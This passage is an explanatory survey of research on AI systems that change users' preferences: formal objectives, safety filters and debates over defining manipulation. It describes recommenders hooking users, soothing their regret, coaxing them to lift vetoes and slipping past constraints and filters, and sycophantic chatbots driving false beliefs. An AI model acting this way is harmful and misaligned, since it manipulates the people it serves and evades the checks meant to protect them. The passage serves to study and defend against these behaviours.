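In one of the paper's examples, ParetoUD allows influence that leaves someone feeling worse. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every self scores the extra water as an improvement. The penalty for anxiety doesn't count against the policy, because it depends on which self does the scoring and is the same whatever the system does. Charlie's real-time score, however, falls from −1 to −5. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

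The result also depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means showing an empty screen worth 0 to both selves, five bait items are better than inaction for both, since the balanced self values them at 2.5 and the hooked self at 10. No other policy is better for one self without being worse for the other, so ParetoUD permits hooking the user.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and use numbers they chose themselves, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general. Their comparisons with existing training methods are looser and assume, among other things, that the system can tell which cognitive state a rater is in. Without this assumption, training combines the scores of many people and selves into an arbitrary mixture, which amounts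 to a privileged judge that nobody chose. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which self counts.

### Asking people what they want to want

None of the eight objectives involves directly asking the user how she would like to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a safeguard needs this information because some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a film that is a guilty pleasure. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, since he feels he is missing out, and a system that kept his tastes fixed would prevent a change he wants.

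People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to develop a taste for opera by listening to it, but not through advertising designed to make her feel uncultured. Ashton and Franklin call such concerns "preference-change preferences" and suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask for her consent before showing it. Film classification already gives viewers a similar warning about content. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender could show users the preferences it has inferred. If a user disagrees that she loves 1970s musicals, the recommender can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

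In a dynamic-reward MDP, a self scores events in the world but can't directly score a change from one self to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest adding such scores. But if the balanced user gives −4 to becoming hooked, her score works like the designer's single penalty of 4, which is enough to protect her over five steps but not over ten. To protect her over any horizon, her wish has to work as a veto rather than as another term in the sum.

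Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences (her preferences about what to prefer) and then change her preferences with her approval. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. Seeing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

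Even a small shift in how users judge their own state can raise a recommender's score. Suppose hooked users regret being hooked, which takes 1 point off each step they spend in that state. Five bait items then score 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, so useful items score higher. Suppose the recommender can also show a reassuring article that scores 0 but permanently removes any regret about being hooked. Showing this article first and then four bait items scores 0 + 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.5. The assistant that soothed the woman's health worries did much the same.

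Such a shift may also be hard to detect from behaviour. In *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), Ashton and Franklin point out how difficult it is to tell whether a system that keeps learning has learned about its users or changed them.

Platforms may have little reason to ask about meta-preferences. If the five-step recommender's owner earns money from engagement, respecting a user's wish not to be hooked reduces the owner's income by about 41%, from 8.5 to 5. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses "performative power", Hardt and colleagues' measure of a firm's ability to change its users' behaviour through an algorithm. A firm with more of this power can gain more by steering people towards behaviour it profits from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to work against users' well-being.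 A consent request designed by the firm that profits from a "yes" is therefore weak protection, unless someone else checks the prediction and the wording.

### Constructive Alignment

The wording of a question about people's preferences can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They argue that people construct preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. They also cite an experiment before the 2018 US election, in which giving up Facebook made people less politically polarised and increased their reported well-being.

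Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward MDP but consider ParetoUD too cautious because it would often recommend inaction. They divide a person's preferences θ into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values, and treat beliefs b separately. They also separate the system's action from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames options, because designers and institutions control the design. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events τ, subject to five constraints.

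| Constraint | Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ_t γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | Conflict between the layers of preference |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | How dissatisfied the final self is with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every step | Distance from the preferences expected under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error at t + 1] ≤ error at t | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences |
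| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants |

Here s_t is the decision context, D_coh and D_refl measure conflict and dissatisfaction, and γ can give later conflicts less weight. The remaining symbols on the right of each inequality are limits that the designer sets. Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, but they use the term differently from Ashton and Franklin. The designer imposes these constraints, and an individual user may not share them.

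Epistemic integrity prohibits some misleading behavior that a rule against lying would allow. If a brother tells his sister about real plane crashes and never about safe flights, he violates the constraint without lying, because her estimate of the danger of flying becomes less accurate. To enforce the constraint, a system would have to know what she believes and how dangerous flying really is.

Reflective endorsement also relies on the final self's judgment, so the woman who now eats badly without worrying would pass. A hooked user who has read the reassuring article would pass too, and the article would even make her more internally coherent. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring short-term choices into line with a person's deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the two disagree, so a system can satisfy it equally well by weakening the commitments.

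Protection therefore depends largely on bounded influence, which compares average preferences:

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t]),

where d is a distance and π₀ is the baseline policy. Suppose θ is a political position between −1 and 1, and a user would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that moves her to either extreme with equal probability leaves the average at 0, so Δ_t is zero and the constraint allows it. Comparing the full probability distributions would detect the change.

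δ_max limits how far a person is from the baseline at any moment, however slowly she got there, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how quickly she changes. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every later step, so a teacher who gets a pupil to love mathematics in the first week uses far more of the budget B than one who does so in the last week. The designer can reduce this problem by using a good human tutor as the baseline, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education.

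The paper presents the framework as a sketch and leaves the layers, distances, limits and baseline open. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction. For an addicted user, that baseline would count help as influence, and the designer would have to decide that becoming balanced again is an improvement.

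## Blocking actions that lead to forbidden user states

A designer who considers some user states unacceptable, such as addiction, can forbid them outright instead of penalising them. Control engineers do this for machines that must never crash or overheat. But an action that is harmless in itself can still make a later failure unavoidable. For example, a car accelerating towards a traffic jam may soon be unable to brake in time.

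### The safe set and the safety filter

The safe set contains the states from which some available course of action avoids every forbidden state. It can be smaller than the set of permitted states. Suppose the recommender with two kinds of item can also show a teaser. The teaser makes a balanced user curious, and a curious user becomes hooked at the next step whatever the system recommends. Only "hooked" is forbidden, but "curious" lies outside the safe set too. A rule that checked only the next state would allow the teaser, and the system could then no longer keep the user from becoming hooked.

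To find the safe set, engineers give each state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is forbidden and positive otherwise. They then calculate a value for each state:

V(z) = max over a of min over h of min{ℓ(z), V(z′)}.

Here, a is the system's action, h is the person's response and z′ is the state that follows. V(z) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system chooses the safest actions and the person gives the worst responses in the model's set of plausible responses. The safe set consists of all states with V(z) ≥ 0.

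In the example, let the margin be −1 for a hooked user and 1 for anyone else. A hooked user stays hooked, so her value is −1. A curious user also has a value of −1, because every item hooks her. For a balanced user, bait and the teaser lead to states with value −1, but a useful item leaves her balanced, so her value is 1. The safe set contains only the balanced state.

A safety filter applies this calculation while the system is running. It has three parts:

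- The monitor checks whether a safe course of action would still exist after the action that the system proposes.
- The fallback policy chooses actions only to avoid forbidden states, without regard to reward.
- The intervention rule lets the proposed action through if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it, for instance with the fallback policy's choice.

When the five-step recommender proposes bait, the monitor calculates −1 and the filter substitutes a useful item. This happens at every step, so the system scores 5 instead of 8.5. Unlike a penalty, the filter works no matter how many points bait is worth. But it can't help a user who is hooked from the start. Her value is −1 whatever the system does, so the calculation can't rank the items.

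### Bajcsy and Fisac's human-AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac extend this method from cars and aircraft to conversations. They treat the interaction as a game played on the joint state of the world, the person and the AI system. Because the system can't observe all of this state, the filter works with the system's own internal state, which for a chatbot could be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far.

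The model of the person is a set of responses that the system should consider possible, given what it knows. An imaginary opponent picks the most harmful response in the set. The designer can include everything a person could do, or exclude reckless behaviour such as knowingly doing something harmful. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot only tells the child to take a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. A filter would change the message to tell the child to take a microwave-safe bowl.

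Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about such filters. If the monitor correctly predicts what the fallback policy can achieve and judges the starting state safe, the system never enters a forbidden state, whatever actions it proposes and however the person behaves within the predicted set. The guarantee holds even if the fallback policy isn't the best possible one, but a weak fallback makes the filter intervene earlier and more often.

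However, the theorem's forbidden states are internal states of the AI system in which it infers that something may have gone wrong for the person. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark on a user. Similarly, a recommender that can't detect when someone is hooked could satisfy the theorem even if it hooked every user.

They offer the framework as a research programme and report no experiment with a filter. Open problems include how wide to make the set of plausible responses and how to express requirements that nobody can list in full. They expect learned filters to provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would remain possible.

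### When no state is safe

A worst-case guarantee may also be impossible. In the version of the example where useful items hook a balanced user with probability 0.1, both useful items and bait can lead to the forbidden state, so the balanced user's value falls to −1 and the safe set is empty. The filter then rejects every action and has no safe one to substitute.

The designer can accept a probability bound instead. Each useful item could carry only about a 1% risk if fewer than 5% of users are to be hooked over five steps, instead of 41%. The designer could also find a safer action, such as a blank page that earns nothing and never hooks anyone. This makes the balanced state safe again, but a worst-case filter would then show only blank pages. With a tolerance of 20%, the system could show two useful items and three blank pages, which would hook 19% of users and earn 2 points.

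Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the formula also has a problem with probability, because it takes the worst case over the person's responses but averages over what the system observes next. Suppose useful items are harmless again, and a quiz hooks a balanced user by chance one time in ten. If the system discovers the result through its next observation, the average value after the quiz is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. This is positive, so the filter allows the quiz at every step, and 41% of users are hooked after five steps. To guarantee that nobody becomes hooked, the calculation must also take the worst case over chance outcomes.

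### From Refusal to Recovery

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such filters for language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Most existing guardrails only block replies that look unsafe, which doesn't help if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their filter, ReGuard, learns a monitor and a fallback policy together.

ReGuard is a filter built by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by trial and error in simulations. For each action, it estimates how close the situation will come to failure if the system acts as safely as it can from then on, rather than the total reward that follows. It reads a text description of the situation, but its training signal comes from the simulated outcome, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter can guard other language models without access to their internal workings.

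In the first test, a model steered a simulated car past obstacles. The table shows how often the car reached the goal safely when each method did all the steering. In nearly all the other runs, it crashed or left the road.

| Method | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| Same kind of training, with direct access to the car's true position | 85.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% |
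| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% |

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. The monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy could not recover, whereas the theorem assumes that it identifies such actions correctly.

Pandya and colleagues also tested the filters as guards that intervened only when necessary. For comparison, they trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger. The car reached the goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because a monitor that looks only one step ahead often detects danger too late, which is also why it would fail to stop the teaser.

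In the second test, a shopping assistant had to get a cart below $50 before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

In the third test, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. The researchers told the filter which way the driver should steer, so it only had to find convincing words. With its advice, an ordinary simulated driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs instead of 44.9%, and a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice did so in 41.6% instead of 26.4%. The filter intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. It faced one fixed simulated driver at a time, so these results are weak evidence about the worst response a real driver might give.

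None of these tests concerned manipulation, but in the third, the filter itself persuaded drivers. With the driver who wanted urgency, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. The warning may have been justified, but the training signal measured only the physical outcome, so a false warning that made the driver steer away would have scored as well as a true one. By the path test, the filter has an incentive to control the driver's beliefs, because they affect how far the car stays from obstacles.

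Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably detects failures. This is easy when the failure is a car crash or a cart that costs more than $50, but detecting that someone has become dependent on a chatbot requires a model of people.

### Forbidden states that the system can't see

A filter can fail even in a simple physical task if it can't observe the quantity that matters. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got too hot. In 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, it failed 85% of the time. With an added infrared camera, which shows temperature, it succeeded every time.

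They distinguish this from cases in which the system can detect a failure once it happens but can't predict it. In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. When the model had only colour images, it rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one. Adding a touch sensor largely solved the problem.

A recommender's safety filter whose only input is clicks cannot distinguish a user who cares about politics from one who doesn't. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general case. If a safe and an unsafe state produce the same internal representation, the filter has to make the same decision for both. It can block the action in both states, which is overly cautious, or allow it in both, which is unsafe.

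Kim and colleagues reduced the first problem by using infrared images only during training, so that the robot learned to infer temperature from colour images. The robot also became more cautious. A platform could similarly interview some of its users during training to learn which patterns of behaviour indicate dependence, but this works only if dependence shows in users' behaviour.

A confident guess about a person can also be wrong, so *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* argues that any check of a robot's filter should account for how well the robot infers people's intentions while it is running.

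### Filters for conversations

Most work that applies this mathematics to language models forbids certain texts and does not model the user's state. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps generated text a fixed distance from what a classifier labels toxic, and tests it on a small model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns similar limits for a model's internal states. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, a filter trained on dialogues in which attackers tried to make a model misbehave. It evaluates the whole conversation and blocks turns that would push it into an unsafe region. These filters can stop an insult or dangerous instructions, but a polite and accurate message that leaves out a product's main drawback would probably pass.

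Picano and Niyato's companion chatbot comes closer, since its forbidden states are stages in the user's relationship with it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies a state that one might forbid, being at least 99% confident of something false, but does not build a filter to block it.

The simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false claim, and weighs evidence by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot tells her one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. A misleading fact multiplies her odds on the false claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so her confidence in it passes 99% once she has heard twelve more misleading facts than helpful ones.

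A chatbot that picks true facts at random leads the user to a forbidden state in less than 1% of conversations. A sycophantic chatbot that invents facts whenever they help confirm her opinion does so in half of them. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts makes this outcome less frequent but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose the facts that agree with her.

Even the impartial chatbot can by chance make the user 99% sure of the false claim, so a worst-case calculation leaves no safe starting belief, as it did when useful items sometimes hooked the user. If the chatbot were allowed to stay silent, the filter could prevent this by withholding any fact that might push her to 99%. But the filter would need information about which claim is false, and Chandra and colleagues don't assume that their chatbot has it. A filter that kept her below 99% on both claims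 wouldn't need that information, but it would also prevent her from becoming sure of the truth.

The user in this simulation is idealised. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead fitted a model to real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influence each other explained the logs much better than one in which the person was the main cause. Over time, the strongest effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A developer may be able to interrupt this part of the loop without knowing what the user believes, for example by removing the chatbot's earlier claims from the text it continues. The logs can't show how people without such delusions would respond, which a filter for the general public would also need to predict.

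### Steering opinions on a platform

Recommender research has more explicit models of how opinions change. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, extend a standard model in which people partly adopt the opinions around them and partly hold on to their original one. For a single user without friends, it reduces to

x(t + 1) = (1 − λ)[w·x(t) + (1 − w)·u(t)] + λ·x(0).

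Here x is her opinion between 0 and 1, u is the position of the recommended item, w is the weight she gives her present opinion, and λ is her stubbornness.

Sprenger and colleagues calculate how far a recommender could move opinions in the long run by always recommending one extreme or the other. If a user's opinion starts at 0.6, with w = 0.5 and a stubbornness of 0.2, the recommender can eventually move it to any value between 0.20 and 0.87. With a stubbornness of 0.8, the range is only 0.53 to 0.64.

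We can add a filter that forbids opinions below 0.3. For the less stubborn user, the filter allows a first item at position 0, which moves her from 0.6 to 0.36. A second such item would move her to 0.26, so the filter requires the second item to be at 0.09 or higher. An item at 0.09 moves her to exactly 0.3. After that, the filter requires items at 0.15 or higher, and the system can keep her at 0.3 by showing items at 0.15. A filter that intervenes as little as possible lets the system move a user all the way to the edge of the forbidden region.

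Sprenger and colleagues' recommenders had no such limit. To increase engagement, they chose one position for a whole network of 20 simulated users. In the most sparsely connected networks, opinions ended up an average of 0.5% away from where they would have settled without a recommender. But the largest shift was more than 90%, even with a recommender that repeated the users' average opinion at every step.

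In a separate test, five moderate users shared a network with one extremist whose opinion never changed and whom the others ignored. The recommender shifted the moderates' opinions towards his, because content that suits everyone is easiest to find when everyone agrees. The version that planned ahead changed opinions about 25% more on average than the version that did not. It had an exact model of how opinions develop, which no real platform has, and both versions relied on the platform being able to measure every user's opinion.

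Later work in this field has mostly relied on penalties. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reward engagement and subtract points for extreme opinions, for departures from the opinions users would otherwise settle on, and for strong recommendations. They prove that opinions remain stable if

w_D + w_P > w_EN² / (4·w_EX),

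where the weights are for departure, extremity, engagement and strength of recommendation, in that order. Doubling the weight on engagement therefore quadruples the penalties needed to meet this condition. In two of their examples outside it, opinions grow without limit. Mariano and Frasca add that this type of controller can't represent safety constraints, which may require other methods.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, prefer penalties when the goal is fairness to users and creators. They argue that a platform should balance fairness against engagement over time, since enforcing fairness at every step may greatly reduce engagement in the short term. This argument is reasonable for an imbalance that later recommendations can correct, but less convincing for addiction, which may be hard to reverse.

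A manipulator can use the same calculations. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) shows how to certify that a controller can bring a population within a given distance of a chosen opinion on a limited budget. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this kind of risk, but they argue that a safety filter's predictions are harder to exploit because the filter only needs to know which responses are plausible, not how likely each one is. This applies only to worst-case filters, since a filter designed to meet a probability bound also needs the likelihoods.

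### Who draws the forbidden region

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways to decide what counts as a failure. Society can agree on general rules, the system can rely on common sense, users can state their own needs, or the system can infer those needs from users' behaviour. As anecdotal evidence that a system can rely on common sense, they show that GPT-4 recognised the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave. People agree far less about which political opinions or habits are failures. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) counts a simulated social media user as addicted if the user has learned a suboptimal way of behaving, but someone first has to decide what would be optimal for that user.

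Another drawback of inferring needs from behaviour is that what the system learns can help it manipulate the user. In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a chatbot picks up signs that a topic distresses a user, perhaps because of a past trauma. It could use this knowledge to avoid the topic or to manipulate her.

Letting users state their own limits avoids some of these problems. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a robot's users specify a forbidden state with an image while the robot is running. In the five-step recommender, a balanced user could forbid the hooked state, and the recommender would then have to avoid it.

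The designer also has to decide whether the user may lift the veto later. Forbidding this leads to reward lock-in. If she may lift it, the system can gain by first showing her the reassuring article about being hooked, so that she lifts the veto. The filter allows the article because she is still balanced after reading it. To prevent this, the designer would have to expand the forbidden region to include states in which the system has talked her into lifting the veto. The designer would then need a way to tell whether she changed her mind because of manipulation or good advice.

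## Whether manipulation can be defined precisely enough to enforce

If a user can lift her own veto, a filter has to detect whether good advice or manipulation changed her mind. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that there may be no exact way to do this, because the everyday distinction depends on a false picture of how people make decisions.

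Three claims are easy to confuse: that manipulation has no exact definition, that nobody has found one yet, and that a particular safeguard can work without one. A long list of failed definitions shows that nobody has found one, but is much weaker evidence that none exists.

### Explaining and manipulating

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised the same issue earlier in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, which he wrote after a colleague named David suggested that manipulation probably has some reasonable definition. Armstrong had once thought so too, but had come to doubt it.

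Armstrong imagines a well-meaning AI system explaining something important to a less intelligent person. It will simplify, leave out details that are arguably relevant, stress whatever helps her understand and play down whatever would confuse her. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Truthfulness doesn't distinguish the two, because a system could manipulate her by telling her the whole truth in a carefully chosen order. The only difference Armstrong can find is whether she understands the situation better at the end. But a designer who rewards a system for improving her understanding is rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind.

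David replied that better understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation. In his example, a gambler believes that one slot machine pays 1 on average and a second pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overrates both machines but plays the second, which is the right choice. Someone then shows her many genuine results from the second machine. She correctly learns that it pays about 2/3 and switches to the first, which she still believes pays 1. Her beliefs have become more accurate, but she earns 1/6 less per game until she discovers her mistake. David would call this manipulation if the other person did it on purpose.

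He still thought it plausible that manipulation has an exact definition, since Armstrong had shown only that simple attempts to define it fail. He thought it equally possible that the definition is too complex to grasp, or that the word covers several conflicting ideas.

Another commenter proposed defining explanation instead, arguing that in computer security it is usually safer to permit only listed actions than to forbid only listed ones, and that teachers seem able to measure understanding. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people use their own values to judge what counts as teaching. He thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that explanation without manipulation could be.

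The commenter suggested that a system could choose facts by their value of information, meaning how much the listener can expect them to improve her decision. David objected that this calculation uses the listener's own beliefs, and by those beliefs information never has negative value. The gambler would expect to gain from seeing more results, even though the person showing them to her knows that she will lose.

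Armstrong concluded that no boundary separates explanation from manipulation, but that explanation does differ from extreme manipulation. Designers can therefore ban some practices, which may be enough for a system with limited abilities.

### Byrnes's argument from free will

Byrnes starts from the premise that people's goals are underdetermined and changeable. People don't fully know what they want in the long run, and they work it out partly through experience and conversation. We therefore can't define manipulation as moving someone away from her goals, because she doesn't have a complete list of them.

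When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, so we say that she wants it. Byrnes's next premise is that most people in Western cultures intuitively treat such a want as having no prior cause, and that the person seems less free once they notice a cause. For example, someone who learns that an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin may feel that the hormone is partly controlling her.

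On this view, an action results from manipulation if tracing its causes leads back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob. But Ahmed's wants always have earlier causes, including his biology, his upbringing and what other people have told him, such as good advice. If every want has earlier causes, there is no natural place to stop tracing.

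Byrnes then considers an AI system that models people well enough to predict how their wants arise and which message would produce which want. He compares influencing people with such a model to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to ask whether you are letting the rocks decide for themselves. As the system's model of people improves, it relies less on the idea of an uncaused will, so a rule based on that idea constrains its plans less.

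An AI system might keep an intuitive sense of manipulation but not use it in planning. Similarly, Byrnes points out that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA because he wouldn't use this impression in the calculations.

Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. People who are good at changing what others want usually describe themselves as inspiring or charismatic. An AI system that learned the word "manipulation" from us might judge its own influence just as favorably. It could gradually shift social norms towards its own goal and regard every step as helpful advice.

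This possibility matters for the human-like AI that Byrnes works on, whose motives would include wanting people to feel pleasure and respecting their preferences and norms. He fears the first motive would slowly weaken the second. He currently guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", the AI safety researcher John Wentworth's term for an exact definition that a designer can rely on even when a very capable system optimises for it.

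### How much the argument proves

A concept can be useful even if people understand it badly. Byrnes himself notes that intuitive physics is wrong in places but that many of its concepts roughly match exact ones. Max Harms makes a similar point about wanting. Control theory can define what a system "controls for" by how it reduces an error. A heating system that acts to reduce the gap between the room temperature and 20°C controls for 20°C, and this description doesn't require an uncaused will.

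Another commenter on Byrnes's post defines deception without referring to free will. One agent deceives another when it makes false or partly true statements that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant his discussion of free will as a proof. He said we can be almost certain that "sock" has an exact definition, even if we can't state it, and he wanted to show that we can't assume the same of "manipulation". He argues against existing definitions by examining them one by one, which is stronger evidence that nobody has found a suitable definition than that none exists.

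The premise about underdetermined goals is harder to answer. The commenter's definition of deception works because it takes the deceived person's preferences as given. Another proposal, by Abram Demski, is to recognise an agent by whether its results are easier to predict than its methods, as with the person drinking coffee. Byrnes tests this on someone whose preferences an AI system has changed, by brainwashing her into wanting as many paperclips as possible. She pursues this goal through ingenious plans, so she is still an agent by Demski's test. The test gives "agency" an exact meaning but doesn't detect the brainwashing.

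### Wentworth's argument that a natural concept exists

Wentworth argues that some exact concept should exist, although he can't say what it is. He assumes that a general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and passing them to other copies of its problem-solver. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* describes a similar feature of human plans. Someone can decide to decorate a flat with paintings and work out later how to hang them, because she can usually do that without changing the rest of the plan.

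Suppose one part of such a system has to dry a wool sweater before an evening out, and another has to make sure the wearer looks nice. The first part could dry the sweater sooner by getting the second to work on drying too. If parts regularly changed each other's goals, the system could never complete a complicated plan. Wentworth concludes that any successful general intelligence must somehow prevent its parts from manipulating each other. He suspects that different systems would arrive at the same solution.

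Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where you focus on one area but still interpret it in light of the whole. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget why they were pursuing it. Byrnes agreed, but thinks they later notice that they have missed their real goal and learn from the mistake.

A third commenter defended Wentworth's argument without assuming separate parts. If you want your future self to buy food, you may set a reminder, but you don't consider making yourself vomit so that you will be hungrier in the shop. Something stops you from treating your future self as an object to manipulate. Another commenter suggested that the planner may lack the option to manipulate. A route planner can choose "turn left" but has no action called "make myself want only to go to the shop". This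 solution is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it would manipulate with the same words it needs for explaining.

The parts of a mind also differ from two separate people in that the larger plan gives each part its goal, so the system has a fixed standard for detecting when another part has interfered. Byrnes makes a related point about AI systems that learn to protect themselves from manipulation. A system whose goal is to have more paperclips can reject any influence that would lead to fewer of them, but a person who is still discovering what she wants has no such simple test.

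A missionary is a harder case than Bob's lie about the button. One commenter points out that the AI system Byrnes hopes for, which keeps explaining until people understand, closely resembles a religious believer who does the same for a false doctrine. Suppose a missionary sincerely but wrongly believes that only members of his community will be saved, and he persuades a woman to give up her career and join. If the two were parts of one mind, his false prediction would be an ordinary error, but replacing her goals would be interference. He does both, because he changes her goals by convincing her of the prediction. Wentworth's argument is a reason to look for a rule, but it doesn't establish how the rule would classify him.

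### Tests based on truth or on the listener

Several commenters on Byrnes's post propose more definite tests. The table applies them to the missionary and the fractions tutor. A good test should classify the tutor as giving counsel.

| Influence is counsel if | Missionary | Fractions tutor |
|---|---|---|
| the speaker truthfully reports what he expects to happen | counsel | counsel |
| it doesn't move the listener's beliefs further from reality or make her values less coherent | manipulation | counsel |
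| its outcome depends on who the listener is | manipulation, if he tries to convert everyone | manipulation |
| it is good for the listener | depends on how her new life turns out | counsel |

The commenter who proposed truthful reporting meant it to apply only to changes in a person's plans. He would let a system change someone's plans by honestly describing the likely results, but would require her explicit consent before it changed her preferences. He would want a system to ask even before making him enjoy salads more than burgers. By this standard, the missionary may tell the woman what he thinks will happen to her soul, but he needs her permission to change what she values. The missionary might reply that he is only telling her how to get what she already wants, which is to avoid suffering.

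If accuracy is the test, the missionary's sincerity doesn't excuse him. But anyone enforcing the test has to know whether his religion is true. He can't reliably check this himself, because he already believes what he teaches. An AI system with a confident false belief would have the same problem.

The test based on the listener comes from an example about pink ponies. Suppose a system's goal is a future full of them. It studies each person and adapts its arguments, so that people who love horses and people who hate them all end up wanting pink ponies. An observer could predict this outcome without knowing anything about the person, but to predict the result of counsel, the observer would have to know what the person is like. The commenter admits that intelligent people should sometimes reach the same answer after good counsel, and in the tutor example every successful student ends up believing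 that ½ + ⅓ = ⅚.

The test would also wrongly pass Kasirzadeh and Evans's news recommender, because it pushed users in directions that depended on who they were.

The commenter applies the test to the speaker's decision-making, not to particular words. If you recommend a slot machine because you believe it pays out unusually often, you are giving counsel. The same recommendation is manipulation if you know the listener will run out of money before the jackpot. To enforce this distinction in an AI system, someone would have to establish what the system expected.

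### Trusting one's later opinions

Demski prefers to ask whether a change of opinion is "legitimate" in the eyes of the person before it happens. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which in its standard form is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p.

If you learned that tomorrow morning you would be 80% sure of rain, you should be 80% sure of it now, because you expect your later opinion to rest on better evidence. This principle of deferring to your later opinions has exceptions, such as the opinions you will have when drunk or after someone has deliberately made you doubt your memory. Many people refuse heroin for a similar reason, although they know that they would want more of it after taking it. Demski calls a process legitimate if it respects the principle.

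Suppose the woman expects that a week with the missionary would convince her. The week is illegitimate for her if she thinks that being convinced this way would be no evidence for his religion, but legitimate if she trusts him as a guide, even though his doctrine is false. Demski accepts that a full account of legitimacy is probably as complex as human values. He suggests training a fast AI system to predict where a slower process that people trust would lead. Byrnes finds "legitimate" more helpful than "not manipulative", but doesn't consider it an exact definition.

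### Averaging over possible selves

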